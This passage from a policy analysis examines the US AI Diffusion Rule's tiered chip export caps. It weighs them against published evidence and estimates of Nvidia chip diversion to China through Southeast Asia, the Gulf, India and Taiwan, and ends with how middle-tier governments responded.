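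The worldwide licence requirement, by contrast, let officials check the buyer, location and intended use before every large sale, and attach conditions. BIS justified it with press reports that Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries. Those purchases already needed a licence under the older headquarters test, which Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) dates to 17 November 2023. But an ordinary buyer in the same country needed no licence, so the seller alone judged whether a customer was secretly Chinese-owned, and BIS might never hear of the sale.

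### Which criterion for allies was about diversion?

BIS gave two criteria for the 18 allies it exempted. Each government had to have "implemented measures to prevent diversion of advanced technologies", and each country needed an "ecosystem" that would encourage firms to use advanced AI in ways that served the shared security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its partners.

Only the criterion on government measures is about diversion, and it is based on what a government has done rather than how many chips have been diverted. A country might therefore meet it with good laws but few customs inspectors, or fail it despite having no smuggling because it had never needed such laws.

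Shared interests could still affect diversion indirectly, because a government that agrees with the United States about China is more likely to investigate a suspicious shipment when US officials ask. But BIS did not make this argument, and its justification for the list of countries changed within the preamble. When it later explained the controls on model weights, BIS cited the "significant economic benefits" of AI use in the same countries and left out security and foreign policy. The White House fact sheet returned to a political justification, describing the allies' technology ecosystems as aligned with US interests.

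Outside observers also saw politics in the list. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) describes the 18 countries as having explicitly aligned themselves with Washington on China, particularly on export controls. This description links a country's own export controls to its foreign policy, and the two may be hard to separate in practice. But a country had to satisfy both criteria, so one with excellent safeguards could still have landed in the middle tier because of its foreign policy.

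### Four aims for one set of caps

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release that the rule would keep the infrastructure for training frontier models in the United States and closely allied countries, and that it would counter "serious circumvention" of the controls. These aims overlap, but a rule could pursue either one alone.

Circumvention covers both smuggling and remote access. The House Select Committee on the CCP, a congressional panel on competition with China, lists the cloud and smuggling networks separately among the ways China gets around the controls. A cap limits both by reducing the number of chips that unvetted buyers hold, which leaves fewer to smuggle or rent out.

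Officials also wanted to keep frontier training at home, a goal separate from preventing diversion. If a Saudi company built a cluster large enough to train a leading model, guarded it perfectly and served only Saudi customers, there would be no diversion, but the project would still defeat this aim. The White House wrote that it was essential not to "offshore this critical technology". The Carnegie Endowment (2024) had earlier described such a policy as a "strategy of control", which keeps the most advanced AI within a small group of US allies.

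The caps also gave Washington leverage over other states and their companies. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes an attempt to use chip exports to influence "geopolitical swing states". The conditions for validated status show what US officials wanted from companies. An applicant had to:

- show that it no longer depended on advanced chips or networking equipment from companies in China or other arms-embargoed countries;
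- follow US restrictions on investment in Chinese technology, even if it was not an American company;
- disclose its joint ventures with Chinese firms and nearly all Chinese ownership stakes in it.

Lennart Heim, a researcher on computing power and AI policy, said companies could not keep "a foot in both camps". He said this in Frazier, Heim and colleagues' *Janet Egan and Lennart Heim on the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), a podcast published four days after BIS announced the rule. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Closing Window to Win* makes the same point more approvingly, presenting it as an incentive for middle-tier firms to disentangle themselves from Chinese technology.

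Some of these conditions plausibly reduce diversion, since a company with Chinese shareholders or partners may have a reason to pass chips on. Others, such as those on clean energy, have little to do with it. A government could double its country's cap through an arrangement that covered clean energy as well as export controls.

The leverage also depended on how many chips a country wanted. Carnegie noted that most data centres hold far fewer than 50,000 advanced chips, but expected India to reach its cap quickly. A small country with modest plans had little reason to bargain. Governments planning very large data centres had the most reason, whether or not their countries had the worst smuggling.

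### The displacement argument

The argument against continuing to add countries to the 2023 controls as problems appeared is that smugglers would move their operations to countries where BIS did not yet require licences.

According to Carnegie, smuggling appeared in Southeast Asia after the 2023 controls on the Middle East and Central Asia, and controls on Southeast Asia would probably shift it again, perhaps to India, other parts of Asia or Latin America. Carnegie suggested that officials might return to something like the tiers if they eventually tired of "whack-a-mole".

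Heim argues that the United States needs to know where chips go and who uses them afterwards, because traders in countries neighbouring China can smuggle chips over the border and data centres there can serve customers in China. Heim also preferred a general framework to case-by-case licensing on administrative grounds. Since 2023, US officials had decided on large Emirati and Saudi projects one licence at a time, on terms they negotiated in private. Under a published rule, every buyer would know what the United States wanted, and many would not need a licence for each shipment.

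The displacement argument is plausible because smugglers can move easily. A trading company needs a registration, a bank account and a delivery address, while BIS may need months to write a new rule. The argument also explains why officials would restrict a country with no record of smuggling. India's place in the middle tier could reflect a prediction that smugglers would move there once other routes closed, rather than an accusation about the past. That makes the argument difficult to test, because it supports controls on a country whether or not smuggling has already occurred there.

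Even if the argument is right, it supports the worldwide licence requirement more than the caps. Once every large sale needs a licence, officials can refuse a suspicious buyer however many chips the buyer's country has already imported.

The rule also left smugglers ways to obtain chips. Companies in the 18 allied countries could buy without a licence, and BIS relied on those governments to prevent diversion. In the middle tier, smugglers could still try to use shell companies to exploit the low-volume exception. Carnegie proposed cutting that exception from about 1,700 H100-equivalents per company a year to about 300, then doubling it annually for three years to allow for better chips. The limit would have ended at 2,400, above the rule's 1,700, so the proposal would have restricted smugglers mainly in the early years.

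A worldwide requirement also needs enough people to enforce it. BIS expected the rule to produce only about 800 extra submissions. But Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said in her discussion with Heim that BIS was reportedly "chronically underfunded" and already struggling to keep up. Licence applications can reveal a suspicious buyer, but staff have to read them carefully and sometimes visit the data centre.

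### What a cap can limit

The number of chips a country loses to diversion is a simple product:

chips lost = chips present × share diverted

A cap limits how many of the chips it covers can be in a country. Officials can therefore put an upper bound on how many of those chips smugglers could divert, even if they know almost nothing about the share that will be diverted. If a country has 50,000 H100s under its cap, it loses 5,000 if smugglers divert 10% and 50,000 if they divert all of them.

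The caps would have limited diversion much less worldwide than in any one country. With about 120 capped countries at 50,000 chips each, BIS would have allowed 6 million chips in total, before counting small orders and validated companies. If smugglers diverted 1% of them, they would get 60,000, more than one country's cap. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody knows the true share and most of the 120 countries would have bought far fewer chips than BIS allowed them. Those unused allowances would also have given smugglers plenty of room to order through other countries, so the caps would have done little to limit the total.

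A cap on each country is better suited to keeping frontier training in the United States than to stopping smuggling, because smugglers can combine chips diverted from many countries. A Chinese data centre could assemble 50,000 chips by taking 2,500 from each of 20 countries, no more than 5% of any country's cap. Frontier training abroad, however, requires a great many chips working together, usually in one place, and six million chips spread over 120 countries would not form a single giant cluster.

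Another problem with the formula is that the share of chips diverted may change when the cap does. Suppose a country would import 200,000 chips without a cap, and Chinese buyers want 5,000 of them, or 2.5%. If a cap cuts imports to 50,000 and smugglers still obtain 5,000, the diverted share rises to 10%, the number diverted stays the same, and only legitimate buyers get fewer chips. A cap reliably reduces smuggling only if it is smaller than the smugglers' demand or if officials are good at refusing them licences.

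The cap makes more sense together with validated status. If unvetted buyers held all of a country's 370,000 chips and let 5% leak, the country would lose 18,500. If they held only 50,000, and a validated company held the other 320,000 and let 0.5% leak, the country would lose 2,500 from the unvetted buyers and 1,600 from the company, or 4,100 in total. These leak rates are invented, but the example shows how BIS could allow many chips into a country and still reduce diversion, provided that validation worked.

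BIS had some reason to expect validation to limit diversion. Validated companies had to arrange secure shipping, report their chips twice a year and let officials review their records on site. An applicant for national status also had to explain how it could verify that chips had not left the country. BIS suggested measuring how long signals took to travel between the chips and secure servers nearby. These conditions could reduce the share of chips diverted, which a cap cannot do by itself. BIS gave two purposes for the caps, and encouraging companies to seek validation was probably the more useful one against smuggling.

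BIS gave every middle-tier country the same starting cap, so the cap was not an estimate of any country's diversion risk. If smugglers diverted 1% of the chips in one country and 10% in another, the losses at the full cap would be 500 and 5,000 chips. To accept the same loss from both, BIS would have had to give the safer country ten times the allowance. It instead left differences between countries to government assurances and decisions about individual companies. A uniform cap was predictable and spared officials from publishing a ranking of more than a hundred states.

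### Remote access

The caps affected remote access only indirectly, by limiting how much computing power unvetted companies could offer for rent in one country. BIS addressed remote access directly through conditions on some buyers and a warning to cloud providers, which mostly concerned training models with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

Validated companies accepted the broadest conditions. Without permission from BIS, they could not train such a model in a middle-tier country, even for themselves, or rent out chips to train one for a company headquartered outside the first tier. They could fine-tune an existing model (adapt it with further training) if this took no more than 25% of the operations used in the original training. National validated companies also had to send BIS a list of their customers twice a year, so officials could have seen which Chinese companies were renting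 chips for smaller jobs.

Buyers using the exception for allies made a similar promise about renting chips for large training runs, but those using the low-volume exception made no promise about renting. BIS could attach conditions to each licence for chips under the country cap.

The warning to cloud providers was a new entry on BIS's list of "red flags", circumstances that should prompt a company to ask questions before going ahead. BIS saw a "substantial risk" of an illegal export when a provider helped to train a model above the threshold for a customer headquartered outside the first tier. Renting out computing power is not normally an export, but the customer may send the finished model's weights abroad, which could require a licence. If the customer did so without one, the provider might have aided a violation. BIS told providers to ask whether the customer planned to export the model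 and, if so, to apply for a licence or tell the customer to apply. The preamble describes the warning as advice for providers in the United States that serve American subsidiaries of foreign companies, but the regulation's wording is broader.

With this warning, BIS used export law to control the models produced by remote training when it could not easily control the rental of computing power. It also extended US jurisdiction to the weights of models trained abroad on US-controlled chips. A Chinese company that trained a very large model in Malaysia would have needed a licence to send the weights home. But anyone who has the weights can copy them across a border in moments, and BIS did not control models whose developers had published the weights.

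The threshold was also high compared with what some Chinese developers needed. Egan mentioned that DeepSeek had reportedly trained its V3 model on about 2,000 Nvidia H800 chips. At 40% of peak speed, 2,000 H100s would take about four years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A developer could therefore have rented a cluster of that size to train a model like V3 without coming near the rule's limits on large training runs.

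BIS placed even fewer restrictions on inference, which means running a finished model. Validated companies could rent out chips for inference and let customers use models over the internet. BIS wrote that it would prohibit this only if the United States adopted equivalent restrictions for computing power at home. That is consistent with the displacement argument, because if a data centre in Riyadh had to turn away a Chinese customer, it would lose business and the customer could lawfully rent the same service in Virginia.

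Heim said the rule governed remote access to computing power "only a tiny bit" and was mainly about where the chips were and who had ultimate authority over them. He trusted Microsoft more than a local state-backed provider to run a data centre in the UAE, and the rule made it easier for companies like Microsoft to build there. US officials can pressure an American owner to cut off a customer, but they first have to decide which customers and uses to forbid.

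The generous treatment of inference was becoming riskier. Heim noted that OpenAI's o1 and o3 models performed better when they used more computing power on a problem, and that one test had cost more than $20,000 for a single task. A Chinese company that could not train the largest models on rented chips might still rent a large amount of computing power to get better answers from a smaller model.

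## Did the tiers match the evidence of diversion?

The tiers only partly matched the evidence. The largest alleged diversions of AI chips to China ran through Southeast Asia, where the AI Diffusion Rule would have introduced both licences and caps. The public case against the UAE and Saudi Arabia consists mostly of business and research ties with China. India had faced no licence requirement before 2025, yet the largest reported re-export from any of these three countries went from India to Russia. Switzerland and Poland got the same cap as Malaysia, although neither appears in the main published list of cases.

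The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published no evidence on individual countries, so any comparison depends on what prosecutors, journalists and researchers have found, much of it after BIS dropped the rule. This evidence varies in strength. A plea deal is close to proof, but an indictment contains only accusations, and trade statistics can show a suspicious pattern that has an innocent explanation. A partnership with a Chinese company is weaker evidence still, because it shows only that a firm might have had a motive or a channel for passing chips on.

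### The United Arab Emirates

Dubai is a major centre for re-exports, and Iran is just across the Gulf. Fortune (2026) reports that equipment from the American server maker Supermicro reached Iran in the early 2000s through a distributor in Dubai. BIS charged Supermicro, which settled the cases in 2006. The episode gives some reason to watch Dubai's traders, but it happened two decades before the chip controls and did not involve China.

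There is less evidence of diversion for AI chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) lists twelve alleged cases from 2024 and 2025 and attributes none of them to an Emirati company. The controls may partly explain this. Sellers had needed licences for the UAE since late 2023, and US officials had been slow to grant them, so the country had relatively few chips that could be diverted.

US suspicion centred on G42, an Emirati technology company that the UAE's national security adviser controls. Huawei had provided G42's technology infrastructure, and Fortune (2023), citing the New York Times, reported that Biden officials were pressing G42 to cut its ties with Chinese companies. The Middle East Institute also mentions G42's partnership with the Chinese genetics company BGI and its significant investments in Chinese firms.

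A more serious allegation came out in October 2025. The Financial Times reported, according to Middle East Eye, that US intelligence agencies learned in 2022 that G42 technology had reached Huawei and helped China extend the range of its air-to-air missiles. If the report is right, the US government already had this intelligence when BIS wrote the rule. But the account comes from unnamed sources and does not identify the technology as AI chips.

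The Biden administration nevertheless supported Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42 in April 2024. Microsoft (2024) described a binding agreement, with assurances to both governments, and a detailed "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement" between the two companies on security and compliance with US trade law. According to the New York Times, as quoted in CRN's *Microsoft To Invest $1.5B In UAE AI Developer G42*, G42 would stop using Huawei's telecommunications equipment and seek permission before sharing certain technology, and Microsoft could audit how G42 used what it received. The White House liked the investment because it pushed Huawei out, according to Lim's *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment* (2024).

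The agreement worked much like validated status, since a single company accepted audits and gave up Chinese suppliers in return for American technology. It did not cover the rest of the country. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions* advised US officials to ask what the Emirati government was doing to separate its other technology companies from China. That is a fair reason to cap the UAE in general while approving G42 separately, as the rule allowed. But it concerns the loyalties of Emirati companies, and there was little public evidence that anyone in the UAE had re-exported AI chips to China.

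### Saudi Arabia

The Saudi evidence consists mainly of research ties. In 2023 King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) released AceGPT, an Arabic language model its researchers had developed with colleagues at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen. Through such a joint project, Chinese scientists might benefit from chips in Saudi Arabia without any chip leaving the country. This is closer to remote access than to smuggling, and much of it would have remained lawful under the AI Diffusion Rule. For example, anyone could download AceGPT, and BIS did not control published models.

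Epoch AI's list attributes no case to a Saudi company either, though Saudi Arabia had faced the same licence requirement as the UAE since 2023. One former senior US official, speaking about loyalty to the United States, told Middle East Eye that the Saudis "might be a little better" than the Emiratis. Officials may reasonably consider loyalty, but it is a political judgment. Of the three countries, Saudi Arabia had the least public evidence of diversion to justify its place in the middle tier.

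### India

In October 2024, less than three months before BIS released the rule, Bloomberg reported that Shreya Life Sciences, a little-known pharmaceutical company in Mumbai, had been sending advanced AI servers to Russia. Evidence from trade-tracking firms pointed to Malaysia as the main source of the servers, according to *Indian Company Allegedly Found Shipping NVIDIA AI Chips From Malaysia To Russia* (Law, 2024). Citing the Bloomberg report, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a Center for a New American Security (CNAS) paper, puts the shipments at nearly 9,000 chips worth $300 million over six months.

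If all of these were H100s, they would equal 18% of India's cap for 2025 to 2027, and more than five times what one buyer could receive in a year under the low-volume exception. Sending them to Russia already required a US licence. But neither Malaysia nor India was subject to the 2023 licence requirement, so US officials had no routine chance to review the sales before the final shipment to Russia. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a drug company would have needed a licence to receive thousands of AI chips in Mumbai. This is the best evidence for including India, although it comes from press analysis of trade records rather than a court.

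There is much less evidence that chips reach China through India. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, or about 540 chips across the three countries at roughly $25,000 per H100.

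### Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand

Singapore and Malaysia have a much longer record of suspected diversion. In early 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misstating the destination of servers worth $390 million. The servers contained Nvidia chips and had gone on to Malaysia, but the charges do not establish where they ended up. Grunewald and Fist also point out that Singapore accounted for 18% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024, far more than the region's AI companies seemed to need. That figure is weaker evidence of diversion than it appears, because Nvidia recorded sales by billing address and many of its customers paid through Singapore for goods delivered elsewhere.

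Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore with data centres in Malaysia, has also come under suspicion. Bloomberg found that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, while Nvidia had counted only about 86,000 at the sites it examined. In December 2026 US prosecutors alleged that a Chinese executive working on Megaspeed's behalf had conspired to divert servers to China. *Chinese CEO Working on Behalf of Megaspeed Diverted Nvidia Chips to China* (2026), an Associated Press story in Broadband Breakfast, calls this the Trump administration's most definitive allegation yet that Megaspeed facilitated smuggling.

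Customs records also provide evidence of diversion through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, but part of it could come from ordinary servers or from differences in how the two countries record goods in transit.

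Shipments into Malaysia were rising quickly too. Taiwan exported $3.6 billion of graphics processors there in the first quarter of 2025, nearly as much as in all of 2024, according to The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia’s gear*. Smuggling is one possible explanation, but Malaysian data centres were also growing, and buyers had a legitimate reason to hurry because the licence requirement was due to apply to them from 15 May. In March 2025, Malaysia's trade minister said the United States had asked his government to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips (Fortune, 2025).

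Some of the concern about Malaysia is that Chinese engineers can use chips there without re-exporting them. Fortune (2025) describes a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with data on hard drives, trained AI models in data centres there and planned to take the models home. Because the chips stayed in Malaysia, a limit on smuggling would not have prevented this, though a cap would have reduced the number of chips available to rent.

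In the biggest prosecution, US prosecutors charged a Supermicro co-founder and two others in March 2026 over servers worth about $2.5 billion, which an unnamed company elsewhere in Southeast Asia had bought in 2024 and 2025. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that servers worth at least $510 million went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) identified the buyer as OBON, a company in Bangkok, and named the Chinese technology group Alibaba as one of several final customers. Quartz (2026) noted that US authorities had not publicly accused either company, and Alibaba denied any business relationship with OBON.

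Two smaller prosecutions also involve the region. In a Florida case, the alleged route to China ran through Thailand and Malaysia (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*). In a case involving the company Hao Global, The Wire China reported that chips were flown from New York to Singapore and then Hong Kong. The table gives the sizes Epoch AI assigns to these cases.

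| Case | Countries on the route before China | H100-equivalents | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro servers | United States, Taiwan, another Southeast Asian country (Thailand, according to Bloomberg) | About 141,000 | Indictment |
| Megaspeed | Singapore, Malaysia | About 111,000 | Press reports of missing chips, then an indictment |
| Order for a Chinese appliance company | Malaysia | 2,400 | Press report |
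| Hao Global | United States, Singapore | 1,776 | Plea deal |
| Florida case | Thailand, Malaysia | 126 | Prosecution |

The twelve cases on Epoch AI's list add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and Supermicro and Megaspeed account for 89% of that. A plea deal supports the figure for Hao Global, but that case accounts for less than 1% of the total. The evidence against Southeast Asia is therefore extensive, but the large quantities are mostly unproven.

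### Cases through first-tier countries

The Supermicro servers also passed through Taiwan, which was in the first tier. The manufacturer often assembled them in the United States and sent them to its own facilities in Taiwan before delivering them to the buyer. Two of the men charged in March are citizens of Taiwan, and one of them was a general manager in the manufacturer's office there.

This does not show that BIS put Taiwan in the wrong tier. The exception for allies would have covered the shipment to Taiwan, but the seller would have needed a licence under the AI Diffusion Rule for the next shipment, to a buyer in Southeast Asia.

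The case of TSMC and Huawei is harder to reconcile with Taiwan's place among the trusted countries. Grunewald and Fist cite reports that TSMC made between 2 and 3 million dies, the pieces of silicon inside a chip, for Huawei's own AI processors. They calculate that this was enough for 750,000 to 1.1 million finished chips. That is more chips than Epoch AI's median estimate of about 466,000 for all those smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. The case involved no Nvidia chips, and BIS addressed the problem in a separate companion rule on manufacturers. Still, BIS had chosen the trusted countries partly for their measures against the diversion of advanced technology, and Taiwan's measures had failed to stop TSMC from making the dies for Huawei.

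The evidence of diversion through Japan is thin. People in the trade told the Financial Times that traders regularly sent Nvidia hardware from Japan, Malaysia and Indonesia to Hong Kong and then on to Shenzhen. Grunewald and Fist quote the remark, which includes no quantities. If it is accurate, hardware was reaching China through one of the 18 exempt allies, and under the AI Diffusion Rule sellers could have kept supplying Japanese buyers without a licence.

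Smuggled chips also came from the United States. Hao Global obtained its chips from Lenovo's distribution centre in North Carolina, and Lenovo believed they were for an American customer. Sorting foreign countries into tiers could not have prevented a purchase like that, although exporting the chips was already illegal.

### Middle-tier countries without known cases

Epoch AI attributes none of its twelve cases to a Swiss or Polish company, and no publicly known diversion route runs through either country. BIS already had both on its older list of trusted states. On the published evidence, the two countries look more like Germany or the Netherlands than Malaysia.

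A clean record is limited evidence of low risk, because most smuggling probably goes undetected, but this is true of first-tier countries too. Suspicion of undetected smuggling therefore cannot explain why BIS capped Switzerland and exempted Ireland, unless BIS had unpublished information about the two countries. Switzerland may have failed the criterion about shared foreign policy interests, in which case its cap had little to do with diversion.

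### Estimates of chips smuggled to China

Known cases account for only part of the smuggling, so researchers have tried to estimate the rest. In 2023 Grunewald and Fist estimated a 50% chance that, assuming a concerted effort, smugglers would take more than 12,500 chips to China in 2024. Their 2025 paper for CNAS raised the median estimate for 2024 to around 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

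The two researchers modelled one pathway of many small purchases and another of fewer, larger ones. For each, they multiplied factors such as the number of sellers and the chips each seller handled in a year. They took ranges for these factors from press reports, then ran simulations that drew random values from those ranges. Their result, as they acknowledge, is an extrapolation from known cases.

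In April 2026, Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how much AI computing power had been smuggled into China through the end of 2025. The first took the alleged smuggling cases, discounted them for claims that might be false and chips that might never have arrived, and scaled the result up for undetected cases. This gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents. The second estimated the volume passing through sellers inside China, which gave about 700,000. A weighted combination of the two gave a median of 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That median would be about a third of China's total AI computing power.

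The result depends heavily on the share of diversion that becomes known, which nobody has measured for AI chips. Epoch AI used a median of about 25%, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, with a range that included 10%.

Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, made a third estimate by projecting the CNAS figure into 2025. All three can be converted to H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of an H100, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes. For most of the smuggled chips this gives nearly the same ratio as TPP, so the estimates are comparable with the cap. The table gives medians with 90% ranges, as Epoch AI reports them.

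| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Cumulative to the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | None | None |
| ChinaTalk | Uses the CNAS figure | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |
| Epoch AI's median as a multiple of one country's cap | 3 | 10 | 13 |

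The three estimates are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI took its assumptions about the number of Chinese sellers in 2024 from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged the Chinese market, the other two estimates probably contain some of the same error.

The December 2026 indictment also suggests that Epoch AI may have counted some chips twice. Epoch AI counted the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases separately because the unnamed buyer appeared to be a different company from Megaspeed. But prosecutors now allege that the defendants sent servers to China on behalf of Megaspeed and other customers (Faisal, 2026, *US Charges Three Men Over Alleged $2.5 Billion Nvidia Server Diversion*). If the two cases overlapped completely, the list would total about 171,000 H100-equivalents instead of 282,000, and the supply-side estimate would fall too. The overlap is probably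 much smaller, since press reports suggest that Megaspeed bought its missing chips from other suppliers.

None of these figures includes chips that Chinese companies rented abroad.

### How does smuggling compare with one country's cap?

One country's cap allowed roughly 50,000 H100-equivalents over three years. Epoch AI's median estimate of diversion in 2025 alone is nearly ten times that, and the low end of its range, 189,000, is almost four times the cap. The CNAS median for 2024 is about twice the cap, although the low end of its range is only a quarter of the cap.

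The known cases support the caps more than worldwide totals would suggest. They involve very large quantities of chips at single companies, although smugglers could in principle have collected a few thousand chips from each of many countries. The Southeast Asian company in the Supermicro case allegedly bought the equivalent of 141,000 H100s, nearly three times a country's cap. The chips missing from Megaspeed's sites amount to twice a country's cap. Under the rule, the licences for either company's host country would have run out long before the company received so many chips, unless it had validated status.

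Smugglers might have adapted by spreading their purchases over more countries. Moving 480,000 H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's 2025 median estimate, would have used up the entire caps of about ten countries, leaving nothing for legitimate buyers there. Smugglers could have done this, but they would have needed more companies and more applications, which would have given BIS more chances to notice.

A licence requirement without caps might have stopped the same two buyers, since officials could have refused them. But the defendants in the Supermicro case allegedly deceived the manufacturer's compliance staff and tried to deceive US government inspectors. If officials had believed them and granted the licences, a cap would still have limited the loss. The two largest cases are the best evidence for this advantage of caps over vetting alone.

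The caps would have done little to stop small diversions. Epoch AI lists one case of about 1,600 H100s and another of 400 older A100s, both small enough to fit within one buyer's yearly allowance under the low-volume exception. Such cases make up very little of the known total, though they are probably the hardest to detect.

### Should a tier reflect future risk?

A defender of the tiers could reply that past cases are the wrong test because smugglers can move. On this view, a tier should reflect where smugglers are likely to divert chips next and how well local authorities could prevent it.

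The number of known diversion cases depends on how closely anyone is looking, and Grunewald and Fist report that a single US export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Enforcement can also make a country's record look worse, so a ranking by known cases would favour governments that never investigate. OECD's *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport* (2026) records that Malaysian customs officers seized 72 servers worth $13 million. In doing what the United States had asked, they added a case to Malaysia's record. Singapore did the same by charging three men.

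Later events also fit the reply fairly well. By January 2025 journalists had reported orders of hundreds or thousands of chips, some through Malaysia, and the Russian shipments from India. Prosecutors allege that far larger diversions in 2025 ran through Southeast Asian countries where ordinary buyers needed no licence. No comparable case has become public in the Gulf, where buyers did need one. This is the pattern we would expect if smugglers avoid countries that require licences, so the small number of known cases in the Emirates and Saudi Arabia is weak evidence that those countries were safe. Both governments also planned very large data centres, so even a low rate of diversion could have involved many chips.

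Future risk can therefore justify licensing for all three countries, and caps for the UAE and Saudi Arabia despite the lack of proven cases. It is less convincing as a defence of the tier boundaries BIS chose. A forecast of diversion would have to be based on factors such as the strength of a country's customs service, its role as a trading hub, or imports that exceed what local companies could use. BIS published no such assessment. On any of those measures, Switzerland would probably have looked less risky than Malaysia, yet the rule set the same cap on licensed chips for both.

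BIS also applied this reasoning only to the countries it capped. If smugglers go wherever licences are not required, exempting 18 allies would have made those countries more attractive to them, and traders had already named Japan as a route. Some allied governments may well have been able to stop the smugglers, but BIS offered no more evidence of that than it had offered against the countries it capped.

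## What did the governments in the middle tier object to?

Most of the governments that complained publicly between January and May 2025 asked why they ranked below countries they considered their equals. Few argued with Washington about smuggling. The governments raised four kinds of objection. The table lists them separately from other critics because companies and commentators often made arguments that governments did not.

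| Objection | Governments and the European Commission | Other critics |
|---|---|---|
| The ranking was unfair or unexplained | Poland, Switzerland, European Commission | Indian commentators, an Israeli member of parliament |
| The caps would harm development plans | Poland, Switzerland, the Baltic states and, more cautiously, India | Research centres and business groups |
| The rule would reduce national sovereignty | Israel's Ministry of Defense | A Swiss non-profit, a Polish research institute |
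| Other safeguards could prevent diversion | The UAE, by presenting itself as a trustworthy partner | Participants in a meeting of Indian and US officials, companies and experts |

### The UAE and Saudi Arabia

According to *The UAE's Trump-Era AI Strategy* (Adamson, 2025), the Emirati company G42 planned to build tens of gigawatts of AI data centre capacity around the world within a few years. Its chief executive spoke of 300 to 500 gigawatts in the long run, at a time when all the world's AI data centres drew about 21. Adamson estimates that each gigawatt requires hundreds of thousands of chips, so even a country cap doubled to 100,000 H100-equivalents would not have filled a one-gigawatt site. G42 would instead have needed national validated status in each country.

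The UAE pressed its case mostly in private. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the country's national security adviser and chair of G42, visited Washington in March 2025. Kachwala, writing for Reuters, relayed a Bloomberg report that Sheikh Tahnoon would push for easier access to American technology, and noted that Abu Dhabi's media office had not responded to questions. The National's *UAE to discuss investments, economic partnerships and chips with Trump administration* (2025) reported that high-performance chips were on the agenda. After the visit, Combs (2025) reported in *'Nvidia has done just fine'* that the chip export policy had come up in several conversations with the White House.

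The official Emirati account, WAM's *Tahnoon bin Zayed concludes official visit to Washington* (2025), lists meetings with Trump, the commerce and treasury secretaries and the director of the CIA. It mentions artificial intelligence and advanced technology but not the chip rule. Most information about the Emirati position therefore comes from journalists, unnamed sources and analysts.

According to Middle East Eye, Tahnoon wanted to persuade the administration that the UAE was a US asset in AI, not a channel for China to get technology. The Middle East Institute thought he was probably seeking a "bespoke" agreement between the two countries. In effect, the Emiratis argued that a reliable partner did not need a cap. Adamson quotes the UAE's AI minister on the need to be "careful with who we work with", and reports that G42 had removed up to $2 billion of Chinese hardware from its data centres.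 Three days after Tahnoon dined with Trump, the White House announced that the UAE would invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. It did not make clear whether the UAE would get more chips in return.

Adamson doubted that the UAE would work only with the United States. In February 2025, 140 senior Emirati officials had gone to China to discuss investment, including in emerging technologies. Bloomberg had also reported that G42 secretly transferred its Chinese holdings to Lunate, another investment company that Tahnoon oversees. Neither the visit nor the transfer involved moving chips, but Tahnoon reportedly kept the Chinese investments, and that affects how much weight his assurances deserve. The investment pledge doesn't affect who would control the chips.

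The middle-tier governments and the Biden administration were closer than the lobbying suggests. In *Tighter US chip rules offer challenges and opportunities* (Pasquali, 2025), Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment says the rule could be seen as turning the Microsoft-G42 deal into "a general framework". On that reading, the administration had already accepted that safeguards at an approved company could substitute for a country cap.

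Much less is on record about Saudi Arabia. The National listed it among the countries considering how to respond to the rule, but reported no statement from its government. Pasquali's sources saw an agreement between Google and the Saudi sovereign wealth fund as a sign that the kingdom could obtain chips on terms like G42's. According to Just Security, Gulf officials also expected the Trump administration to make the best chips easier to get. That expectation would have given them little reason to object publicly to a rule they thought would not last.

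### India

The Indian government reacted more calmly than Indian commentators did. Financial Express' *Govt looking at impact of US curbs on AI chip export* (2025) reported that, within days of the rule's release, the commerce and information technology ministries were studying its effect on the national AI programme. An unnamed official told the Economic Times that the rule was "not an immediate crisis". Outlook Business' *Will American Curbs on AI Chip Exports Hurt India's AI Mission?* reported that India would raise it through the Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET), its technology partnership with the United States. Abhishek Singh, who heads the AI programme, spoke on the record to Grover in *In talks with the US for easing of AI chip curbs*.

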